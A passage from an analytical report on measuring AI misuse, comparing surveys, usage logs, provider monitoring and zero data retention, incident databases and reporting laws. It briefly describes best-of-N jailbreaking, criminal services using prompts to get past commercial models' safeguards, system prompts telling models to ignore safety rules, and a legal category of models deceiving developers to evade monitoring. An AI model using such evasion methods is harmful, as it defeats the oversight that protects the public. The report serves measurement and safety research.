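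Later work suggests that part of the problem is the period people are asked about. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, software on the phones of 495 adolescents recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents reported 1.44 hours when asked about the past year and 1.63 when asked just after the tracking. Close averages can still hide large individual errors that cancel out. Past-year answers correlated with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, while the tracked hours did not, so the errors may depend partly on how people feel.

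Parry and colleagues explain that people recall frequent, routine behaviour, such as screen time, especially badly. Someone who has made a single sexual deepfake probably remembers it but has a reason to deny it. Errors about screen time go both ways and partly cancel in an average, whereas fear of punishment leads people to underreport misuse, which a larger sample doesn't correct. Respondents may also be unsure whether they broke a rule, as some of the students in Newton's survey were.

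### What students remember of their ChatGPT use

Coursework is the best case for comparing surveys with usage logs, because students constantly use AI for it and researchers have often surveyed them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) collected both kinds of data on the same people. In spring 2025, they had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay within 35 minutes. About half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. A language model later sorted their prompts by purpose, and about a week after the session the students reported what they had used AI for.

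| Purpose | Share of students in the logs | Share who reported it | Reported share divided by logged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 0.82 |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 0.59 |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 0.61 |

The students reported fairly accurately whether they had used AI at all. Permission to use it raised use by 65.9 percentage points in the account records and 60.9 points in the students' own reports. They underreported drafting and editing more, which are the kinds of help teachers are most likely to forbid.

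Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain the gap, since the researchers had told these students that AI was "completely allowed". Some may have been embarrassed, and others may have forgotten. The model may also have counted a request for one sentence as drafting when the student did not. The group had only about a hundred students, so the gap for drafting is roughly a dozen people. The experiment is good evidence that students under-report writing help even when it is allowed, but the ratio of 0.59 is too uncertain to apply to other surveys.

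Direct observation can also miss violations that people admit in self-reports. The students then took a test that allowed no aids, with two staff members watching each room. Earlier access to AI raised the share of students the staff saw breaking the test rules by 5.6 percentage points, and the share who admitted breaking them by 9.6 points. The difference between these increases could be due to chance.

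### Why nobody can subtract one figure from the other

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), a report from August, puts US prompts about classwork and homework at more than 460 million messages a week at the height of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. Anthropic had analysed student conversations in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, it started from a million conversations by people with university email addresses and kept 574,740 academic ones from 18 days. Surveys of cheating produce a different kind of number:

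| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US messages about classwork and homework | Peak week of the school year | More than 460 million |
| Anthropic | Academic conversations from university email addresses | 18 days | 574,740 |
| Chirikov's survey | US undergraduates who submitted AI content knowing it might not be allowed | Surveyed in spring 2024 | At least 9% of AI users |
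| Newton's survey | UK undergraduates who said they had cheated with AI | Past 12 months | 8.9% when asked directly |

Usage logs and surveys can measure cheating in different units, so subtracting one figure from the other does not show how much cheating students hide. For example, a provider might find that 30% of coursework messages were requests for finished text, while 9% of students admitted cheating. The 30% is a share of messages and the 9% is a share of people, so the 21-point difference is not a share of either.

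Estimating the number of people from the number of messages requires knowing how many messages each person sends. If the average is 20 a week, 460 million weekly messages come from 23 million people, but if it is 100, they come from only 4.6 million. Not all of these people are undergraduates. OpenAI found that 18- to 21-year-olds made up around 25% of users in its homework analysis and sent 30% of the messages, so most of the activity came from other age groups, and some of it may have come from parents helping their children.

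Surveys and logs also count misuse over different periods. A student who hands in one chatbot essay during a 30-week school year counts as a cheater in a survey about the past 12 months. In the logs, that essay would appear in only one of the 30 weeks.

Even if the surveys and logs covered the same people and weeks, the logs would show that people got help, but not whether that help was forbidden. OpenAI also identified as many as 70 million conversations a week, across all countries and ages, in which people tested their own knowledge. Of these, 58% included the learner's own attempt at an answer, which suggests practice. But OpenAI says its broader homework analysis "does not yet establish" how often people were practising productively and how often they wanted a quick answer.

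Anthropic came closer to answering the question by separating direct requests for a result from conversations in which the student worked through the material with Claude, and by dividing each group into solving problems and producing content. Each of the four resulting groups made up 23% to 29% of conversations, according to The Decoder, so about half were direct requests. A direct request for the answer to a multiple-choice question could come from a student revising at home or from one taking a graded test. The purpose is clearer in some conversations, such as those in which students wanted a text reworded to get past a plagiarism checker.

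The missing information is usually the teacher's rule, and rules vary. In the student survey in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), 75% reported habitually using AI in written assessments. Sixteen percent said they could use it to refine text but not to generate original content, 8% said they could use it in limited sections, and 6% said they were fully encouraged to use it. The same logged request to improve a paragraph could therefore be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another.

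A survey can ask about the rule but doesn't record the prompts. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), students had to choose a label for the role AI had played in an assignment. The labels weren't defined, so two students with the same chat history could choose different ones. Students also had to recall, well after finishing the work, whether they had sent 3–5 prompts or 6–10. The paper suggests checking such answers against server logs.

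Finally, each company's logs cover only its own product, while survey questions usually cover AI in general. Computer science students accounted for 38.6% of the users in Anthropic's sample but only 5.4% of US students, so the sample represents students as a whole poorly. If a history student drafts an essay with ChatGPT and rewords it with Claude, a survey counts one person who cheated. OpenAI's logs record only the drafting and Anthropic's record only the rewording, and neither step may look like cheating on its own.

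### Chatbot help in paid surveys

The closest thing to a misuse study that links surveys with usage logs concerns paid survey takers, some of whom ask a chatbot for the answers. This breaks the rules only when a study forbids it, but the research shows what happens when researchers combine the two kinds of data.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying and pasting while people filled in a survey about drones. They then asked participants whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect payment. On the recruitment site Prolific, all 150 participants said no, although the copy-and-paste records suggested AI use by 4 of the 50 who took the basic version. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site, Xu and Malkin suspected 41 of 49 participants of using AI, but only 19 admitted it. They could not check whether some of the suspected participants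 had written their answers in another program first, but the Mechanical Turk result is hard to explain unless many people falsely denied using AI.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained complete chat histories from 408 weekly ChatGPT users who also worked on Prolific, along with records of 712,930 submissions they had made there. The researchers used a model to classify the chats that took place during a task by whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer.

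In the logs, 68.4% of the 408 workers got help with at least one submission, but only 1% of their submissions were assisted. The figures differ this much because most workers asked for help very rarely, while 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, most of them different people. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Only about 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT weekly, so the two groups differ. But even if everyone who said yes was a weekly user, the rate among weekly users would be about 18%, far below 68.4%.

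Workers may have lied, though a list experiment in the same survey gave an estimate of only 14.2%, not significantly higher than the one from the direct question. They may also have forgotten. The average worker in the linked data had made about 1,750 submissions, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help with two of them a couple of years ago might honestly answer no.

The classifier's mistakes may also account for some of the gap, because a single wrong flag would count a worker as a user. On average, each worker used ChatGPT during about 13 tasks that the classifier labelled as done without its help. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 20 such tasks, a worker who had never had help would have about an even chance of being counted. An error rate of that size is possible, since the classifier's labels matched a human reader's on only 88 of 100 submissions. The 68.4% figure is therefore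 much less certain than the finding that assistance was rare.

Sehgal and colleagues also could not say how often workers had broken a study's rules, because the chats seldom included its instructions. They confirmed an explicit ban on AI in 61 assisted submissions. Researchers had reached a decision on 60 of these and paid for all of them. A count of rejected work, which resembles a provider's count of banned accounts, would have included none of these submissions.

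### Emotional and companion use

Emotional attachment to a chatbot is not misuse, but it is a useful comparison because many people would be embarrassed to admit it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked users' survey answers to their conversations.

In November 2024, the researchers used an 11-question pop-up to survey heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random group of other voice users. OpenAI received 4,076 responses and linked them to internal account identifiers. Automated classifiers searched transcripts of the users' voice conversations for signs such as affection or requests for support, and kept only the resulting labels. No person read the conversations. For each user, the researchers calculated the share of conversations in which each sign appeared.

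Survey answers and usage logs broadly agreed. People who considered ChatGPT a friend showed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations. But the comparison covered only around 400 users, because it was limited to people who had completed the survey and whose conversations were mostly in English. It also compared group averages, which can differ clearly even if many individuals' answers do not match their behaviour. Phang and colleagues warn that people who chose to respond may not be typical.

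The result is encouraging for studies that link surveys to usage logs, but less so for studies of misuse, because admitting fraud carries a heavy penalty and calling ChatGPT a friend carries none. Whether users see ChatGPT as a friend is also a matter of feeling, which they know best, while whether they committed fraud is a matter of fact.

Differences in wording can still produce very different rates. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their *main* reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot. Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship. A person can come mainly for entertainment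 and also have one affectionate conversation, so the gap between 11.8% and 92.9% doesn't show that users were hiding something. Role-play also makes the count harder to interpret, because a romantic scene may be part of a story.

### What a linked study of misuse would need

Student cheating is the most practical subject for such a study, because it is common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred. Researchers would first have to define it as a specific act, such as handing in at least a paragraph written by a chatbot when the assignment forbade it. They would use the same definition in the survey and in the log analysis. They would also need each assignment's instructions and the finished work. Without the finished work, they could not tell whether a student had used what the chatbot wrote, a problem that Sehgal and colleagues also had with survey answers.

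The survey and the logs should cover the same weeks, and students should answer soon after those weeks end, because timing mattered so much for adolescents' screen time. The logs should also come from every chatbot the students use. In the Prolific study, 76.5% of the 408 workers used another AI service more than once a month, and the study had no records from those services.

Researchers can cover several providers by asking users, instead of the companies, to request their own chat histories and share them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of histories from Prolific users who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants received $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations, with small extra payments for other files. These histories may be incomplete, because users can delete conversations before they request the file and may have used a second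 account or a model on their own computer.

A provider could avoid some of these gaps within its own product by linking users' survey answers to their usage data. Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to question users of its consumer plans. The company says it may combine answers from interviews since 23 March 2026 with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of how each person uses Claude. The stated purpose is to learn how people's views relate to their use, but the link could in principle also show where answers and behaviour differ. However, it covers only Anthropic's products and excludes business and API customers. Anthropic's safety staff may also review an interview if the company's systems flag it under the usage policy, so a user who admits to fraud could come to the attention of the team that investigates it.

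Once researchers had both records, they would not have to treat either one as the truth. Suppose 60 students admit cheating, the logs and assignments show it for 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The survey has then found 30 of the 50 in the logs, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all cheats, the total is

estimated total = admitted × logged ÷ on both lists = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain only 80 students, so the other 20 would be on neither. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that neither list contains false cases and that appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. Students who lie in the survey may well be the ones who delete their chats, in which case the true total would be higher than 100.

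### Who would refuse to take part

These records contain private information, so researchers must get consent, but the people of most interest can then decline to take part. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students have cheated. If 40% of the honest students share their chats but only 10% of the cheaters do, the study will include 360 honest students and 10 cheaters. Even if the researchers identified every cheater in this sample, they would find a cheating rate of 2.7% instead of 10%.

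Low participation makes this a serious risk. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* reports that typically only 13–35% of participants comply when asked to find and upload records of their phone use, which are far less revealing than chats. Sehgal and colleagues drew their workers from an earlier study, in which 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified shared their ChatGPT histories. Of those 767, 425 later shared their Prolific records.

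The design reduced one kind of selection bias. Participants had shared their chats months earlier for an unrelated study, so they could not have withheld them to hide their use of AI on Prolific. Those who later shared their work records used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not. This suggests that heavy users were no more likely to withhold their records, but the two groups may still have asked ChatGPT for very different things.

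The approach was also less open with participants. The consent form said that the researchers might connect responses to "prior research records", without specifically naming the ChatGPT histories. More offenders will refuse if researchers explain the purpose fully, but with a vaguer explanation, participants do not quite understand what they are agreeing to. That may be tolerable when the worst consequence is a lost survey payment, but it is much harder to defend when the records could lead to expulsion or prosecution.

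Some people do share sensitive material. Nearly a third of the chat sessions that Character.AI users gave to Zhang and colleagues contained dark role-play about illicit or taboo subjects. But the role-play was fiction, whereas a record of a real offence is evidence against the person who shares it. Even students in a single course were reluctant to be identified. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) found that more than a quarter of respondents to an anonymous survey admitted plagiarism with AI, but only one student in the class of 120 agreed to be interviewed.

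## Misuse that providers' logs do not contain

Chatbot providers usually have copies of the chats that users refuse to share with researchers, but some misuse is missing from providers' logs too. A business can have a contract under which the provider stores nothing, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home sends nothing to a provider. Other misuse appears in a provider's logs but not in the statistics it publishes.

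If a data source covers a share c of all use, then

overall rate = c × rate in the covered use + (1 − c) × rate in the missing use

Suppose a provider's statistics cover 70% of all use and show misuse in 0.02% of conversations. If the other 30% is no different, the overall rate is also 0.02%. If misuse is ten times as common there, the overall rate is 0.074%, and about four-fifths of all misuse is unmeasured. People planning crimes have a reason to choose tools that keep no records, so this kind of misuse is probably more common in the unmeasured 30%, but how much more common is unknown.

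| Missing use | Who can see it | What outsiders know about its size |
|---|---|---|
| Business and API traffic | The provider, the customer and sometimes a cloud company | Selected cases, but no misuse rates |
| Customers with zero data retention | The customer, and the provider's software while it handles a request | Very little |
| Open-weight models run privately | Whoever runs the model | Scans find only servers left open to the internet |
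| "Nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes | The app's operator | Estimates of website visits |
| Operations spread over several models | Each provider, for its own part | Cases that investigators managed to piece together |

### Business customers and cloud platforms

The main usage studies by Anthropic and OpenAI leave out business and API traffic, although the companies' investigators can search much of it. Anthropic, for example, found the studio behind the deceptive dating apps in its API traffic. Outsiders learn about such operations one case at a time and can't tell what share of business use these operations account for.

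Businesses can also use a model through a cloud company, without dealing directly with the developer. When they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon is the data processor, and any prompts that must be kept stay in Amazon's environment, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The record of someone misusing Claude may therefore be held by a company that did not build the model and publishes no threat reports about it.

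Google's rules depend on the customer's contract. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* explains that Google can store logged prompts for up to 90 days, that authorised employees may read the flagged ones, and that customers can ask to opt out. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, so the same misuse of the same Google model could be logged for one customer and not for another. A separate process for what Google Cloud calls Google Frontier Models covers responses as well as prompts.

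### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or responses after returning the answer. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with others.

Some attacks are visible only when many requests are compared. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A classifier that misses one version can easily miss the next, but the attack is obvious in a record of all of them. Anthropic adds that espionage and extortion campaigns also emerge only across many requests.

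For this reason, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as a standard option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models affected by November, including the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2. The company keeps prompts and responses from these models for at least 30 days and scans them automatically. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation if, for example, the software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention.

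The rule has exceptions. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic intends to move these businesses to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option to keep stored data in the customer's own cloud. Customers can also choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Zero data retention is still available for older Claude models, which can also write phishing emails.

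Ordinary fraudsters probably account for little of this gap, since zero data retention isn't available on consumer plans and a business has to request it. The greater danger is a customer that passes its access on to others, as the covert platform for life scientists did. Even a few such customers could hide very serious misuse.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has tried to keep zero data retention and still detect patterns. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, the company previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Further detail comes from Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which an AI consultancy describes OpenAI's guide for customers who install it. Together, the two accounts describe the following steps:

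1. OpenAI's software checks each exchange on its own, as it already did for these customers.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
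3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, coordination between accounts, or an attack disguised as routine research.
4. If these systems find a risk, OpenAI learns the category of the activity and its severity. It can use this signal to decide whether to act against the customer.
5. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. It may send the relevant content to OpenAI to appeal or to explain what it was doing.

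OpenAI's staff do not see the prompts or responses, even when the system flags them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps those images for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. It is also developing a version that stores the records on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ordinary ChatGPT users are unaffected because zero data retention never applied to them.

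OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Convective says the rollout began on 22 September, but its account from the end of that month relies on the installation guide and does not mention a white paper. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much misuse the system misses or how often it raises false alarms.

Private Safety Processing should work best when the customer is honest. If a bank employee uses the bank's account to plan a fraud, the bank has the evidence and a reason to investigate. But if the customer is running the fraud, only the offender can read the evidence. OpenAI can still close the account based on the alert, but it can't find out who the victims were or what the customer took from them, as it was able to do in the "Date Bait" case.

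The system also cannot produce a reliable misuse rate by itself. OpenAI could count alerts by category, but someone would have to read the exchanges behind them to find out how many were correct. Only customers can do that, and they have less reason to cooperate when their alerts are more serious.

OpenAI may soon see even less of what some customers do with its models. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company began testing Private Inference with a few business customers. The system keeps prompts and responses encrypted while the model processes them in isolated hardware that, in theory, OpenAI's engineers cannot look into. It is used alongside Private Safety Processing, so alerts could become nearly all that OpenAI knows about misuse by these customers.

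### Private models, nudify apps and mixed operations

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids monitoring without needing a contract. The developer sees, at most, that someone downloaded the model. Download counts are of little use for measuring misuse, because a hobbyist might use one download for an afternoon and a criminal group might use one for years, and people can share copies.

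Sexual deepfakes are probably the kind of misuse that providers' logs miss most. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Whenever the reports identified the nudify tool, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have any record of the images.

The people who run nudify apps have no reason to publish how many images the apps produce, so researchers count visits to their websites instead. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, estimated that 34 such services had 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. In 2025, the publication Indicator estimated that 85 nudify sites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The two figures don't show a decline, because they cover different sites. They also don't measure the number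 of victims, since one visitor may make nothing and another may upload photographs of a whole class. But millions of monthly visits are strong evidence that demand is large, and a study of only the major chatbots would miss them.

Other operations use the major chatbots for only part of the work. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation, as the dating-app studio did. Each provider may then see only a piece that could be innocent, and if one of the models runs on the offender's own computer, no provider sees the work done with it.

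An operation split across several providers can be overcounted or undercounted. If three providers each recognise their part and publish a report on it, a reader who adds up the reports will count one operation three times. If each provider has an independent 30% chance of recognising its part, the chance that at least one does is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). But if the operation is recognisable only from all three parts together, the chance that any provider recognises it may be close to zero unless they share what they know.

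### Criminal forums and exposed servers

Researchers can learn something about private use from what criminals write to one another. In 2023, the security firm Sophos searched criminal forums for discussions of AI. On two of them it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period, and many of the writers were sceptical. That was good evidence against claims that AI had already transformed cybercrime, but it is now three years old. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a maturing underground market for AI tools.

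In a 2024 study of this market, Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University identified 212 malicious services built on language models and traced them to eight underlying models. They also collected 182 prompts that the services used to get past the safeguards of commercial models. Some products that looked like independent criminal AI were therefore commercial models under a different name. Their traffic does reach a provider's logs, but the provider sees the reseller's account rather than the criminals who pay for the service.

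Forum posts are a poor basis for estimating how many offenders use AI. Sellers exaggerate what their products can do, and satisfied buyers may never post again. Skilled groups are more likely to plan in private chats, which researchers can rarely access. A rise in posts could also mean only that the subject has become fashionable. Forums are good evidence of which tools are for sale, their prices, and what buyers complain about.

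Scanning the internet for model servers gives a more direct view of private use. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported on 293 days of scans for Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on a user's own machine. They found about 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries. They could read the system prompt, the standing instruction that shapes a model's answers, for about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity.

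This percentage describes how people had set up the models, not what they did with them. A server with an instruction to ignore all safety rules may belong to a fraudster or to someone who writes violent fiction. The sample also includes only people who left a server open, usually by mistake. A careful criminal would put the same model behind a password, and the scan would miss it. The scans show that a lot of AI use happens beyond any provider's monitoring, but 7.5% is not an estimate of how much of it is misuse.

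### Counting Grok's images

Sometimes a model's output is public, so outsiders can count it without access to the logs. From late December 2025, large numbers of people on the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised by its definition, so it estimated 3 million such images overall. It found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, and from these it estimated about 23,000 overall.

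The main strength of this design is random sampling. With 20,000 images, chance would move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is based on far fewer cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, though even the lower end is a large number for 11 days.

Definitions affect these estimates much more than chance does. The group counted realistic images of people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear. *The New York Times* separately estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images from nine days of the same period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. It left out men and children and called its estimate conservative. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge the total by more than a million.

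Neither total counts victims, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyse the prompts and so could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. The 3 million also includes images of invented models in swimsuits. The estimates exclude images made privately in Grok's own app. They are still the best public measurement of image misuse on a major service, because they have a known denominator and a random sample. Most services do not post their output publicly, so researchers can't repeat the exercise on them.

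### What incident databases record

Incident databases cover publicly reported harm from any provider and any kind of tool. Li and colleagues combined two databases whose editors review each submission, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers used a tenth of the cases to agree on categories, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, what the harm was and what caused it.

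Malicious use was the most common of 14 causes, contributing to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%). Problematic data collection contributed to 86 and hallucination, in which a model presents false claims as fact, to 56. An incident could have more than one cause. Malicious use was also the most common cause for images, video and audio, and much of it involved deepfakes. Most incidents harmed people or organizations that had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a fake nude or a company whose employee took a call from an AI clone of an executive.

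The 40% is a share of reported incidents, not of AI use. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, the two "wrongdoing" categories together made up about 0.027% of ChatGPT responses. The share of incidents is more than a thousand times as high because people don't report uneventful conversations to incident databases. Li and colleagues also assumed that someone had been harmed when a report was unclear, so their data are better for describing kinds of harm than for measuring how much harm occurred.

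What enters these databases depends mostly on news coverage, which favours harm that people can see. Li and colleagues expect deepfake impersonations to be overrepresented because they are sensational and easy to understand, and forbidden AI use at school or work to be underrepresented because people conceal it. This bias can make the rarer of two problems look more common. Suppose criminals make 100 celebrity deepfakes and send a million AI-written phishing emails, and journalists report half of the deepfakes but only one in 100,000 of the emails. A database would then contain 50 deepfakes and 10 phishing emails, although the emails were 10,000 times as common.

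Journalists also prefer what is new. Once frauds with cloned voices are common, journalists report one only if the victim is famous or the loss is huge. A count of incidents can therefore level off while the misuse keeps growing. It can also rise sharply when a new tool makes an old kind of fraud newsworthy again.

Language is a third filter. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The "Date Bait" scam, which targeted Indonesian men, became known because OpenAI investigated the scammers' accounts. If the scammers had used a private model and only local newspapers had covered the scam, an English-language database might well have missed it.

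Incident counts can also obscure the scale of misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode, including later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. Under that rule, the 3 million Grok images could count as one incident, the same as a single fake video of a politician.

Two careful teams could also report very different incident totals for the same year because they chose different databases. Allmendinger and colleagues found 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, but 6,129 of them came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports automatically. Li and colleagues left that monitor out because of its automatic curation and broader definition of an incident.

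### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies disclose the risks behind these incidents. US securities law requires listed companies to describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. Two versions of Claude sorted the incidents and the relevant passages into 24 types of risk. On 100 incidents, the main version's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

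For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event:

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Even the first row overstates what an outsider can learn, because a general warning about the type of risk was enough for an incident to be counted there. After most of the 845 incidents in that row, companies left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of all the incidents, fewer than 2%.

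These incidents include car crashes and other system failures, so the 50% does not measure misuse alone. In the categories closest to misuse, companies failed to disclose the risk type in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, and in 97% (62 of 64) of those involving disinformation and surveillance. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies rarely mention harms that cost them nothing. For example, when criminals run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose money and Meta is largely shielded from liability.

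Since ChatGPT appeared, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure has fallen, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies disclosed more kinds of AI risk. But these disclosures describe possible dangers and give little indication of how often any of them occurred. And 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no listed company. OpenAI, which was not in the sample, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

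Filings are a poor source for measuring misuse. A researcher could use them to find out which risks a company expects to cost it money, but not how many people used its models to defraud someone.

### Incident reports required by law

New laws in California and New York require AI developers to report some incidents to the state. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

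The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

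Customer misuse would mostly have to qualify as a catastrophic risk, which means that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

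New York's RAISE Act largely follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

Almost all of the misuse that investigators have described falls below these thresholds. The 50 scam groups in the invented example of yearly harm took $2.5 million in total, and a single fraud would have to take 400 times that to reach $1 billion. A teenager's deepfake of a classmate and a student's chatbot essay are also far below the limit. Even the ShinyHunters theft, with about 200 victims, may not have caused $1 billion in damage. A developer can also argue that an attack had meaningful human oversight if people chose the targets and directed it.

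The thresholds make sense for a law about catastrophes, since a state office could not investigate every romance scam. They also mean that millions of cases of everyday misuse could occur in a year with no reports. The duty to report child sexual abuse material has no such threshold, so that category has far more official reports than any other.

Researchers will see little of the detail even when a developer does report. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note.

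## Setting safety priorities from biased evidence

Safety teams cannot get a full count of misuse from official reports, but they still have to decide which requests to block, whom to investigate and when to release a model. Each of the four methods is better suited to some of these decisions than to others.

| Method | What it observes | Likely direction of error | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
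| Usage analysis | Requests and replies in the traffic it covers | Too high for mild, common misuse because of false alarms; too low for rare misuse and for offenders outside the sample | Tuning classifiers |
| Threat-intelligence reports | Whole operations that investigators caught | Too few offenders; published cases are more serious and novel than typical ones | Tracing an actor |
| Red-team tests and trials | What people can get a model to do under set conditions | Too high for casual offenders; too low for patient, well-funded groups | Setting a release threshold |
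| Surveys and interviews | What people admit to or have suffered | Too low where people fear punishment or do not notice the AI; too high for rare acts because of careless answers | Helping victims |

Different safety decisions need different evidence. Engineers tuning a classifier need many real requests, including harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Usage logs provide these, and engineers can improve the classifier without knowing how many offenders there are. An investigator tracing an actor learns more from one complete account history than from a large sample of conversations. Before releasing a model, a company has no public usage to study, so it has to set its threshold from tests. Victims can describe what they lost and what help they needed, which an offender's chats seldom reveal.

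None of the methods can rank kinds of misuse by total harm, because each captures a different share of each kind. People still have to set priorities, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers mention with recorded incidents. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with 17% of the risks in a repository of academic work and 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, especially for fraud and manipulation.

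The five-point gap in malicious use between the researchers' risks and the incidents may be smaller than it looks, because people labelled the risks and a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried that model on the researchers' 967 risks, it wrongly put 32, about 3%, under malicious use. A similar error rate among the incidents could explain over half of the gap, unless the model also missed real cases of malicious use. The developers' 4% partly reflects copying, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates.

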